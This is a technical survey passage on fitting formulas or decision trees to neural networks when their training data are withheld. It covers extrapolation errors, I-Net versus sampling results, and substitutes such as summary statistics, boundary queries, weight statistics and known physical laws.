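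The network's continuation beyond the training data is sometimes correct. If the target is linear, a ReLU network can learn it everywhere, provided the training data cover all directions from the origin. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when the data covered only some directions, for example when some inputs were always positive. Inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as is common, do not meet this condition. Rocha and colleagues give $|x|$ as another favourable case because it consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network trained on an interval that contains the corner continues the function with almost no error.

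Outside their training data, networks can also behave quadratically or drift towards a constant. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, shows that the theory behind the linear result gives quadratic behaviour at points near the origin when these lie outside the training data. Rocha and colleagues also discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues in which networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became more unusual. One cause is normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that standard networks can grow without bound far from their data and that a single normalisation layer prevents this. A classifier that drifts towards a constant may assign a large part of the input space to one class for no reason connected with the task.

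### A worked example

An idealised network has one input and training data spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has learned $x^2$ perfectly on that interval, and above 1 it continues along the tangent, so $\lambda(x) = 2x - 1$ there. A real ReLU network would follow the parabola in short straight pieces and leave it at a slightly different slope.

An investigator who does not know that the training data stopped at 1 spreads queries evenly from 0 to 10. The table shows how well three formulas match the network's outputs, first on the queried range and then on the range of the training data.

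| Formula | R-squared, 0 to 10 | R-squared, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $2x - 1$ | 0.9994 | −1.25 |
| $1.98x - 0.87$ | 0.9995 | −0.48 |
| $x^2$ | −35 | 1 |

The second formula is the straight line with the least squared error over the queries, which a program with a numerical optimiser would find. Both lines fit the queried range almost perfectly, but from 0 to 1 they do worse than a constant. The formula $x^2$ is exactly right there, but the search would discard it because it scores −35 on the queries.

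This has two causes. First, $2x - 1$ is wrong only between 0 and 1, where its mean squared error is 0.2. Nine in ten queries fall outside that range, so the mean squared error over all queries is only 0.02. Second, and with a much larger effect, the variance of the network's output is 0.089 from 0 to 1 but 32.7 from 0 to 10. The error is therefore 2.25 times the variance on the narrow range and 0.0006 times the variance on the wide one.

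More queries would not help. With 10,000 of them, about 1,000 would fall between 0 and 1, enough to reveal a parabola, but still only a tenth of the total. A longer formula could fit better, and a search allowed to use the maximum function could find the exact one, $2x - 1 + \max(0, 1 - x)^2$. But a user who already has a five-node formula with an R-squared of 0.9994 has little reason to look for a better one.

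The line $2x - 1$ can fit better than $x^2$ even when the guessed range is less wrong than this. If the queries run from 0 to 2, the two tie, with a mean squared error of 0.1 each, and on any wider range the line has the lower error.

The same reasoning applies with any number of inputs. Let $p$ be the density of the training distribution and $q$ that of the query distribution. If $p(x) \le K q(x)$ for every $x$, then

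$$\int (\lambda - g)^2\, p\; dx \;\le\; K \int (\lambda - g)^2\, q\; dx$$

so the mean squared error on the training distribution is at most $K$ times the error on the queries. In the example, $K$ is 10, and the line $2x - 1$ reaches the limit exactly, with 0.2 against 0.02. When each input's range is $c$ times too wide, $K$ is $c^d$ for $d$ inputs. With 15 inputs and ranges only twice too wide, $K$ is 32,768, and of 10,000 evenly spread queries, an average of 0.3 land among the training data. A surrogate that matches the network almost perfectly everywhere is still safe, since $K$ times nearly nothing can be small. A short formula rarely comes that close.

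With one input, the investigator could plot the network's output and notice that the curve turns into a straight line at 1, but nobody can make such a plot for 23 inputs.

### I-Nets that output decision trees

Marton and colleagues redesigned their I-Nets for this situation. In their 2024 study, they explain classifiers instead of networks that output numbers, and they use decision trees as surrogates.

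A tree with three levels of tests has seven tests and eight leaves. For each test, the I-Net outputs a score for every input variable, and the tree tests the variable with the highest score. It also outputs a separate threshold for every variable, because a sensible threshold for one may be meaningless for another. For each leaf, it outputs the probability of the second class. With 23 inputs, this makes 330 numbers. A second version outputs *soft* trees, which test a weighted sum of all the inputs at each node and are more flexible but much harder to read.

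The larger change is in how they train the I-Net. The 2022 version relied on evenly spread inputs throughout. For the new version, Marton and colleagues generate a different kind of dataset for each example network:

1. For each input variable, they pick one of five families of distributions (uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson) and two random settings for it. They draw some of the values with the first setting and the rest with the second, then rescale the variable to lie between 0 and 1.
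2. They label the first half of the rows as one class and the second half as the other, and discard the dataset if a linear boundary separates the classes.
3. They train a network on the dataset and keep its weights.

The loss then measures how well the tree reproduces the network's classes on the points used to train that network. The I-Net never receives those points as input, but the loss favors trees that are accurate on them, so the I-Net can learn to use any information about them that remains in the weights.

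The competing method was ordinary distillation. Marton and colleagues queried each network at 10,000 random points (more did not help) and fitted a tree to the outputs with a standard algorithm. They drew the points in three ways: from the same mixture of distributions that generated the I-Net's training data, uniformly between 0 and 1, and from a standard normal distribution.

The comparison used eight real datasets, mostly from banking and medicine, where privacy could plausibly keep the data from an investigator. Fidelity was measured on held-out real rows, and the sampling results are averages over ten draws of the query points. The last column is an inference, explained below, about the score of a surrogate that always gives the class the network chooses most often. It is not a result from the study.

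| Dataset (inputs) | I-Net | Mixture | Uniform | Normal | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (9) | 95.5 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| Medical insurance (9) | 82.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | about 53 |
| Breast cancer, original (9) | 97.1 | 83.6 | 39.4 | 31.9 | 68.1 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic (10) | 80.4 | 56.4 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 71.4 |
| Heart disease (13) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 60.0 |
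| Cervical cancer (15) | 84.7 | 65.4 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 84.7 |
| House loans (16) | 100.0 | 77.0 | 96.9 | 59.8 | 86.9 |
| Credit card default (23) | 75.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 | 34.3 | 74.7 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 59.7 | about 70 |

The I-Net had the highest average score and the best score on six of the eight datasets. Sampling scored higher on the other two, medical insurance and heart disease, with all three ways of drawing the points.

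For soft trees, the I-Net averaged 92.1%, compared with 82.8% for uniform sampling, 76.1% for the mixture and 51.3% for normal sampling. Uniform sampling beat the I-Net on medical insurance (91.2% to 77.4%) and on the diagnostic breast cancer data (97.5% to 94.6%). The two tied at 100% on the original breast cancer data and on house loans. Marton and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the flexibility of soft trees, which makes them less likely to neglect an important region. This explanation fits the inequality above, since a closer match on the queries leaves less error for $K$ to multiply.

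### What a constant would have scored

Some of the sampling scores repeat suspiciously. On the original breast cancer data, normal sampling gave 31.88% for both ordinary and soft trees, with no variation over ten draws. The 2022 preprint of the study by Marton and colleagues also includes soft trees that test one variable at a time, and uniform sampling gave 31.88% for those too. Scores repeated in the same way at 28.57% on the diagnostic data, 60.00% on heart disease and 13.11% on house loans.

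These trees probably put every real row in the same class. Such a tree agrees with the network on exactly the rows where the network predicts that class, so its score doesn't depend on the method used to build it. If so, trees that always predict the other class should have scores that bring the total to 100%, and several do. The preprint contains scores of 39.33% and 60.67% for Titanic, 15.29% and 84.71% for cervical cancer, and 25.27% and 74.73% for credit card default.

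The larger member of each pair is the score of the best constant. Where only one member appears, the other can be found by subtraction. For medical insurance, no repeated score gives this figure, so the table uses the share of the larger class in the data. All of this is inferred from the published scores, because neither version of the study reports a constant baseline.

The sampled trees look even worse against that baseline than Marton and colleagues suggest. The mixture and uniform strategies beat the best constant by about three points on average, but only because of the medical insurance dataset. On the other seven datasets they average 71.1% and 70.4%, while the best constant averages 72.4%. An investigator without the data could not have used this baseline, because they would not know which class to pick. Still, a surrogate that scores below it gives no evidence of how the network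 distinguishes one real case from another.

Results also varied by dataset, which is not visible in the averages. Uniform sampling gave informative trees for Titanic, medical insurance, heart disease and house loans, scoring 10 to 36 points above the constant, but it scored about 30 points below the constant on both breast cancer datasets. Querying without the data therefore works in some cases and fails in others, which is a weaker conclusion than the study's statement that I-Nets "consistently outperform" sampling.

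The I-Net's results need the same correction. On cervical cancer it scores the same as the constant, so its tree probably gives every patient the same class. On credit card default it beats the constant by 1.1 points, or 32 clients out of 3,000. Its trees for Titanic and the original breast cancer data beat the constant by 35 and 29 points, and clearly describe some of what the networks do.

The baseline also changes how to interpret the study's ablation, a test that replaces one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Ordinary-tree I-Nets averaged 50.7% when Marton and colleagues trained them with the 2022 method and 86.2% with the new one. On seven of the eight datasets, the old I-Net scored the same as a constant. Most of the gain of about 36 points therefore comes from replacing trees that ignored their input with trees that used it. For soft trees, the score rose from 86.4%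 to 92.1%, though the old method was better on medical insurance.

Several of these comparisons use small test sets. Seven have between 30 and 133 rows, and a single row of the heart disease data changes a score by 3.3 points. The I-Net's scores do not vary over the ten trials, which suggests that each dataset had a single network and only the query points changed. The results also lack a tree fitted to queries at the real training points, which would show how much of the sampled trees' error comes from the missing data and how much from the limits of a small tree.

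Marton and colleagues show a tree fitted to sampled points failing in a test with two inputs. The network put many points in a small corner region into one class. A tree fitted to the training data found that region, and so did the I-Net's tree, which had a fidelity of 99.8%. The trees fitted to sampled points described a large, nearly empty region and missed the corner, and the best of them had a fidelity of 36.2%. But the data for this test came from the same generator as the I-Net's training data, which favoured the I-Net.

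### A failure the investigator cannot see

Marton and colleagues used the mixture strategy to query the network that predicts credit card defaults. The resulting tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the sampled points but only 25.3% of the real clients.

The tree first splits clients by whether they paid more than 373,000 Taiwan dollars in a month half a year earlier, and it classifies everyone above that amount as safe. This split was useful on the random queries, but only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much. Of the rest, 29,928 ended up in one leaf, labelled as defaulting. The tree predicted default for all but seven of the real clients, although about 78% of the 30,000 did not default.

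This case also shows that knowing the range of each variable is not enough. Marton and colleagues had rescaled every input to lie between 0 and 1, so every uniformly sampled query was within the range of each variable. But real clients occupy a small part of that cube, with most payments far below the maximum. Many of the queries described clients who could not exist. For example, the data code a client's sex as one of two numbers, and a random query usually falls between them.

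The I-Net's tree for the same network first splits on whether the client's latest payment was at least three months late. Marton and colleagues found that about 78% of all clients in the data did not default, compared with only 29% of those with such a delay. The split is therefore sensible, although the tree does barely better than a constant.

An investigator without the data would have seen the 82.7% but not the 25.3%. Testing on held-back queries guards against formulas that fit fluctuations, but it does not help here because those queries come from the same wrong distribution. In the worked example, fresh queries between 0 and 10 would again give about 0.9994. The problem also affects more complex trees. In the preprint, a soft tree for the credit network agreed with the network on 90% of the sampled points and 25% of the real ones.

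Marton and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify such a misconception without the training data. That is true of a single surrogate, but an investigator who fits more than one can at least check whether the choice of query points matters. Fitting one formula to queries between 0 and 1 and another to queries between 0 and 10 would give $x^2$ and $2x - 1$. This disagreement shows that the choice matters, but not which formula describes the network in the region of the training data. Agreement between the formulas would be reassuring only if one of the query distributions happened to cover that region.

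### Would formulas fail in the same way?

The 2024 study used trees as surrogates, so it does not measure how symbolic regression behaves without the training data. The reasons to expect symbolic regression to fail in the same way are theoretical. It starts from the same table of queries as a tree algorithm, and every row counts equally in the error, wherever the query lies. The inequality above holds for any surrogate. Formulas are also short by design, and the study's results suggest that badly placed queries harm simple surrogates most.

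Symbolic regression may perform differently from the trees of Marton and colleagues, which were fitted to the classes the network chose. It could use the network's probabilities instead, which carry more information per query. A smooth formula may also suit some networks far better than a tree with eight leaves. If a network is close to one short formula over the whole queried region, the placement of the queries hardly matters. That was true of the polynomial networks in the 2022 comparison. But for networks that output numbers, a formula dominated by extreme outputs outside the data can be wrong by any amount, so R-squared can fall below zero, unlike fidelity for classes.

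No published study appears to have withheld a network's training data from a symbolic regression program and then scored the resulting formula on those data. Abroshan and colleagues recommend their symbolic surrogates for cases where privacy rules out access to the data, because the method only needs to query the model and can use as many random inputs as the user wants. In their test on yacht data, however, they fitted the surrogate on the same 80% of the rows they had used to train the network, so its R-squared of 0.993 measures how the method performs when the data are available.

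Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, also had the training data. They trained a network to recognise phases of matter in measurements of atoms held in a grid, then fitted a quadratic formula to the network's classifications. They scored the formula by how often it agreed with the network on held-out measurements from the same experiments. Studying the missing-data problem would require fitting a formula to the network's outputs on inputs from too wide a region, then testing it on the real data.

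### Where should a surrogate be faithful?

Calling the formula $2x - 1$ a failure assumes that the network's behaviour between 0 and 1 is what matters. Marton and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that a short surrogate cannot match a network everywhere, so it should be right where there are many real cases. They are less interested in how the network treats cases "that do not occur in reality". This is hard to dispute for the bank's usual clients. A tree that is wrong about three quarters of them is useless as an account of how the bank treats people, even if it is accurate for clients who don't exist.

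Other users need a formula that also matches the network outside the training data. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a method for finding situations in which a system breaks its requirements. A neural network learns how the system changes over time, symbolic regression turns the network into a formula, and an optimiser uses the formula to search for failures. The optimiser can search anywhere in the domain, so the method samples the network in more areas than the training data cover. It still uses the dataset to choose among the candidate formulas, comparing their error on the trajectories it contains.

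Safety is another reason to examine a network's behavior outside the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* points out that unseen inputs can produce extremely large outputs, which could be dangerous in a critical system. In the worked example, someone who relied on $x^2$ would expect the network to return 100 for an input of 10, but it returns 19. If the system could receive an input of 10 in use, that error would matter more than a small one at 0.5.

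Even on the real data, overall fidelity can hide errors on small groups. A surrogate that was wrong about all six clients with very large payments would lose only 0.02 percentage points of fidelity. An auditor checking whether a network treats a small group unfairly needs a surrogate that is accurate for that group. The people who apply to a bank next year may also differ from those in its training data.

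The investigator's question determines which region of inputs to study, and therefore how much the missing training data matter. An investigator who wants to describe the network on every input the system accepts needs the permitted range of each variable, which the system's documentation or input checks may provide. The difficulty is then to cover that region with enough queries. Describing how the network treats its usual cases requires knowing what those cases look like, which the permitted ranges do not show.

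## What can stand in for the missing data?

An investigator without the training data usually still has a few records, the range of each variable, the weights, or a physical law that the inputs obey. Some of these help place queries where the real data lay. Others only make a formula easier to find, and the formula will still be wrong if the queries come from the wrong region.

### A few real records

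Even ten real records can show that a surrogate describes the network in the wrong region of its input space. The records don't need labels, since the network supplies the outputs. Marton and colleagues' tree for the credit card network looked good on random queries but agreed with the network on only about a quarter of the real clients. A tree that poor would agree with the network on eight or more of ten randomly chosen real clients about once in 2,200 tries.

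Ten records are too few to fit a formula on, but the investigator can query the network at many slightly altered copies of each record, much as SLIME mixes real neighbours with random points around a single input. The copies cover only the kinds of client in the sample. If a group makes up 5% of clients, a random sample of ten records will include nobody from that group about 60% of the time. No published study appears to have measured how a formula's fidelity improves as real records are added.

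### Records with missing fields

A bank might release records with the sensitive columns blanked out. In an ordinary table, filling a gap makes the row inconsistent, because the recorded output still corresponds to the original value. Suppose the outputs come from $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$ and someone replaces every missing $x_1$ with its mean, 0.5. On those rows the correct formula predicts $x_0$, so its mean squared error is 0.028 instead of zero.

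Someone who can query the network avoids this problem by submitting each filled-in record and using the network's output for it, so every row is a correct input-output pair.

The filled-in records may still be unrealistic. If $x_1$ is set to 0.5 in every record, the search returns $x_0$, which fits the filled-in table perfectly but omits the effect of $x_1$. Copying the missing value from a complete record with similar entries keeps more of the real pattern. If the whole column is missing, the investigator has to fill it with values spread over its permitted range. This idea seems to be untested on networks.

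### Ranges and summary statistics

If a network was trained on rescaled inputs, anyone who uses it on raw data needs the rescaling rule. That rule often contains each variable's minimum and maximum in the training data, or its mean and standard deviation, so an owner who shares a working system may also share these figures.

Input ranges alone were not enough for the credit card network. Apolloni and Damiani (2020), in *Learning simplified functions to understand*, propose a method that could use them. It treats a trained network as an oracle, restricts the inputs to a region of interest, and approximates the network with a weighted sum of low-degree polynomials, each in one input. Such a sum can't express a product of two inputs. For $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$ on the unit square, a sum of one-input functions reaches an R-squared of 0.94 at best and doesn't show that the two inputs interact.

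Means and standard deviations help much more when there are many inputs. Suppose a network has 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About half of all real records lie within two standard deviations of the mean on every input, but only about one in a million queries do if each input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An investigator who also has the correlations can draw queries from a normal distribution that matches them.

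Such queries still miss coded values, such as sex recorded as 1 or 2, and long tails, such as a few very large payments. The investigator can correct for coded values by hand, but needs some knowledge of the variable to correct for a tail.

### Queries near the decision boundary

A classifier's behaviour depends only on where it switches from one class to another. Braun, Mundt and Kersting (2024), in *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access*, use this to generate inputs without any training data. Their method, CAKE, starts from pairs of random inputs and assigns the two members to different classes. It then changes the inputs step by step to reduce a sum of penalties. One penalty pushes each input towards its assigned class. Another is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the pair,

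$$\lVert \lambda(x_i) - \lambda(x_j) \rVert^2$$

which pulls the two together until they sit on either side of the boundary. Random noise in the updates spreads the pairs along the boundary.

The noise and the pairing matter because inputs drift far from the boundary when they are optimized only to look as typical of their class as possible. In a two-dimensional test with interlocking crescents, a student network trained on such inputs learned a straight boundary.

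A student trained only on CAKE's inputs correctly classified 78.9% of the real test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with 91.8% for the network it imitated. Smaller students did worse. On images of clothing, a half-sized copy of a small network scored 76.5% with CAKE and 89.7% with ordinary distillation on the real images.

CAKE needs the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which plain queries don't provide. An investigator could estimate it by changing one input at a time. Repeating the published experiment that way on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, would take about 100 billion queries. Making 10,000 synthetic clients for a network with 23 inputs would take about 60 million queries, which is feasible if the network is small.

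Braun and colleagues tested CAKE only on images and only with neural networks as students. SRNet, the closest attempt with symbolic regression, also sampled points near class boundaries and did poorly on the mushroom data. CAKE may not work well for short formulas, because it spreads points along the network's boundary without regard to where the clients are, and the credit card network's boundary runs mostly through regions without clients. Unlike a student with millions of parameters, a formula with 20 nodes can't copy the whole boundary.

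### Queries that vary one input at a time

Scientists often hold every factor but one fixed. Jiang and Xue (2023), in *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming*, build this into the search. For the network that computes roughly $x_0(x_1 + 0.5)$, it works as follows:

1. Hold $x_1$ at 0.2 and vary $x_0$. The outputs follow $0.7x_0$.
2. Hold $x_1$ at 0.8 and vary $x_0$ again. The outputs follow $1.3x_0$.
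3. The form $Cx_0$ fits both times, so the program freezes it. The constant $C$ changed between trials, so it probably stands for an expression in $x_1$. A constant that stayed the same would probably be a true constant, and the program would freeze it too.
4. Let $x_1$ vary as well, and search only for a replacement for $C$. The program finds $x_1 + 0.5$.

This can make the search far smaller. For the target $(x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4)(x_5 + x_6)$, with only addition and multiplication allowed, about 158 million expression trees have the right size. With only $x_1$ varying, the target reduces to $(x_1 + C)D$, and only 64 trees have that size. Each later step replaces a constant with a short expression. Jiang and Xue prove that for products of this kind, the ordinary search grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while their method needs a number of small searches that grows linearly.

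In tests on randomly generated formulas, the method recovered the exact formula in 64% of two-input cases that used arithmetic and reciprocals, compared with 44% for ordinary genetic programming. On the most complicated formulas with those operations, which had six inputs, its median normalised error was 0.012, compared with 0.381 for genetic programming. The advantage was usually smaller than this, and Eureqa was more accurate on all the three-input formulas. Ordinary genetic programming sometimes did better when noise was added, but a network's outputs have no noise.

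Jiang and Xue acknowledge that controlled experiments can be expensive in the real world. On a network they take very little compute, so it is surprising that nobody seems to have tried the method on one. One obstacle is that the program freezes a form only when its mean squared error is below 0.01. The ripples in the example network have a mean square of 0.001, so they would not prevent this. But a network further from any short formula might never meet the threshold, and the search would then lose most of its advantage.

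Planned queries also don't reveal where the training data lay. If an investigator holds 22 inputs of the credit card network at arbitrary values, those values describe one imaginary client. Real records, if available, are the natural source for these values.

### Traces of the data in the weights

Training leaves some information about the data in the weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, examined networks trained to play simple games on a 10-by-10 grid. When an input was zero throughout training, its weights received no updates and kept their small starting values. A map of the first layer's weights shows roughly where objects appeared during training. One network, trained only briefly on a game with nine holes, had used six of them, and its weights showed exactly those six. An investigator could set the unused inputs to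 zero when querying the network. With tabular data, the weights could similarly show which categories never occurred in training.

Some networks also store statistics on purpose. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, keeps a running mean and variance for each unit so that it can rescale the unit's activity. If the first layer normalises the sums $w_k \cdot x + c_k$ before applying the nonlinear function, the stored mean $m_k$ and variance $s_k^2$ satisfy

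$$m_k \approx w_k \cdot \mu + c_k, \qquad s_k^2 \approx w_k^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_k$$

where $\mu$ contains the means of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances. Both equations are linear in the unknowns. With 5 inputs and 25 units, there are 25 equations for the 5 means and 25 for the 15 entries of $\Sigma$, so an investigator could normally solve for all of them. With 15 inputs and 75 units, the means are still recoverable, but $\Sigma$ has 120 unknown entries, too many for 75 equations. The solution is approximate because the network gathered the statistics while its weights were still changing. The plain networks in the I-Net comparison store no such statistics.

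For images, DeepInversion, a 2020 method that Braun and colleagues describe, uses the stored statistics of many layers. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the network assigns it to a chosen class and the activity in each layer matches the stored values. Braun and colleagues list these results on CIFAR-10 for students of the same design:

| Method | What it uses | Student accuracy |
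|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | real training images | 94.3% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | stored statistics, adjusted to the student | 93.3% |
| DeepInversion | stored statistics | 91.4% |
| CAKE | input gradients | 78.9% |
| DeepDream | input gradients | 30.0% |

The imitated networks differed, and CAKE's was about four points less accurate than the others. Even so, the stored statistics made up for nearly all of the missing data. This is the strongest evidence that any substitute works, but it concerns large student networks and images. Nobody appears to have fitted formulas to inputs rebuilt this way.

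### Turning weights into a polynomial

Another option is to skip the queries. NN2Poly, which Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, introduced, calculates a polynomial directly from the weights. It replaces each unit's nonlinear function with a Taylor expansion, a polynomial that matches the function closely near zero. For a unit that computes $\tanh(0.5x_0 + 0.5x_1)$, the expansion $\tanh u \approx u - u^3/3$ gives

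$$0.5x_0 + 0.5x_1 - \tfrac{1}{24}(x_0 + x_1)^3$$

Each later layer adds up the previous layer's polynomials and expands again, until the last layer yields a polynomial in the original inputs. With third-order expansions and four hidden layers, its degree would be 81, so Morala and colleagues cap the degree, usually at two or three.

The expansion fails far from zero. At $u = 0.5$, it gives 0.458, close to the true value of 0.462, but at $u = 2$ it gives −0.667 instead of 0.964. Morala and colleagues prevent this by scaling the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and training the network so that the absolute weights into each hidden unit add up to 1, which keeps $u$ between −1 and 1. For one test network with three hidden layers, the polynomial matched the outputs closely only when this constraint was applied, but the constraint made the network learn more slowly. An investigator who receives a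 finished network can't add the constraint. ReLU also has no Taylor expansion at zero because it has a corner there.

On a dataset of forest plots with 54 variables and seven forest types, the polynomials gave the same type as the network on 99.3% of test plots. Always giving the network's most common answer would have matched it on 51%. Polynomials of degree one, with 55 terms each, did as well as polynomials of degree two, with 1,540. At degree three, with 29,260 terms, agreement fell to 95.3%. Since linear formulas were enough, the network was practically a linear classifier, perhaps because of the constraint. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks that compute strongly curved functions.

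NN2Poly only partly avoids the problem of where a formula should match the network. Its polynomial is most accurate where the sums entering the units are close to zero, regardless of where the real data lie.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a simpler conversion for networks trained on true-or-false formulas that combine inputs in pairs. If two inputs have strongly correlated weights in the first layer, the method treats them as a pair in the formula. It almost always recovered the whole formula when the network had enough training data to make few errors on new inputs. The method relies on knowing in advance that the formula consists of pairs.

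### Language models that read weights

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could work out what some small networks compute from their weights, without running them. Goworek and colleagues gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of a network that plays the game Breakout. Each wrote a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had itself written the network's weights to encode a strategy it had planned, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero.

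Trained networks were much harder. When Astra was shown networks trained on three new games, it usually recovered where objects appear on the board but missed most of the rules. In a game about hitting moles, it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it.

Asking a language model to guess the missing dataset is risky. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 read image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. It correctly named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on it, but gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs. An investigator who queried the misidentified networks with CIFAR-10 images would be using the wrong data, and the networks' outputs would not reveal the error.

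*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes ten tasks that require reading a network's weights without running it, such as naming the environment in which it was trained. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. These scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged by the benchmark's automatic checks count as zero until someone reviews them. The tasks the paper describes don't include writing a formula for what a network computes.

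Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, instead trained a language model to read weights. It predicted the outputs of unseen transformers of about 2,000 parameters with 99% accuracy. When it had to simulate even one block of a network in a single step, its accuracy got no higher than 45%, so they had it do only the multiplications by weights and left the rest to ordinary code. The result is impressive, but anyone who has the weights can run the network directly, so the simulation doesn't help find a formula.

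### Known laws

A scientific law can also replace data, as it did for the networks in *SymTorch* that learned three physical systems from ten points each. For heat spreading along a rod, the temperature $u$ at position $x$ and time $t$ obeys

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the material. Training penalised the network for errors on the ten points, and also for violating this equation, the starting temperatures and the conditions at the ends of the rod. The equation needs no measurements, so training can check it at any position and time. It therefore constrains the network in places where there are no data, which ordinary training doesn't do. A network with the same architecture but without the penalties predicted the temperatures much less accurately.

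This is the only substitute here that researchers have tested with symbolic regression on trained networks, and PySR recovered the exact solutions. The case is unusually favourable because the equation, the starting state and the conditions at the ends already determine the answer. Someone who knew all three could have solved the equation without any data points.

An auditor can't add such a penalty to a finished network, but can use a law to choose queries. If a network takes the positions of planets, the auditor can simulate possible orbits and query the network on them. There is no comparable law for bank clients, only a few rules, such as that a person's age can't be negative.

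### Estimating the risk

An investigator who can only guess at the data can still estimate how much the guess matters, for example by searching the permitted range for the largest gap between the formula and the network. The idealised network from the previous section computes $x^2$ up to 1 and $2x - 1$ above it. The formula $2x - 1$ fits this network almost perfectly on queries from 0 to 10, but an optimiser searching that range would find a gap of 1 at $x = 0$, where the network returns 0 and the formula −1. That gap is about seven times the typical error.

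A small maximum gap between the formula and the network is reassuring whatever the training distribution was, provided that distribution lay within the searched range. A large maximum gap may occur only at inputs that never arise. With many input variables, the optimiser may also miss the point where the gap is largest.

Another way is to fit formulas under several plausible query distributions and compare them. The investigator can also fit one formula to all the distributions together, dividing the squared errors on each by the variance of the network's output there. For queries from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 10, the formula $2x - 1$ has scaled errors of 2.25 and 0.0006, respectively, and $x^2$ has 0 and 36. The longer formula $2x - 1 + \max(0, 1 - x)^2$ has zero error on both. The search therefore favors it over $2x - 1$ much more strongly than when the wide range dominated the fit.

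Marton and colleagues fitted trees under three query distributions, so their published scores allow a rough check of whether disagreement between the trees is a useful warning. On medical insurance, the three trees' fidelity to the network on real data differed by less than three points, and all were above 88%. On house loans, credit card default and the original breast cancer data, fidelity differed by 37 to 52 points, and at least one tree did far worse than a constant. But on cervical cancer, fidelity differed by only about 11 points, and all three trees did worse than a constant.

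These figures come from real data, which the investigator wouldn't have. The investigator would have to compare the surrogates on invented inputs, and nobody appears to have tested, for trees or for formulas, whether disagreement on those inputs predicts error on the real ones. The closest thing in symbolic regression is Jiang and Xue's check that a form fits in every trial, which they tried only on equations they already knew.
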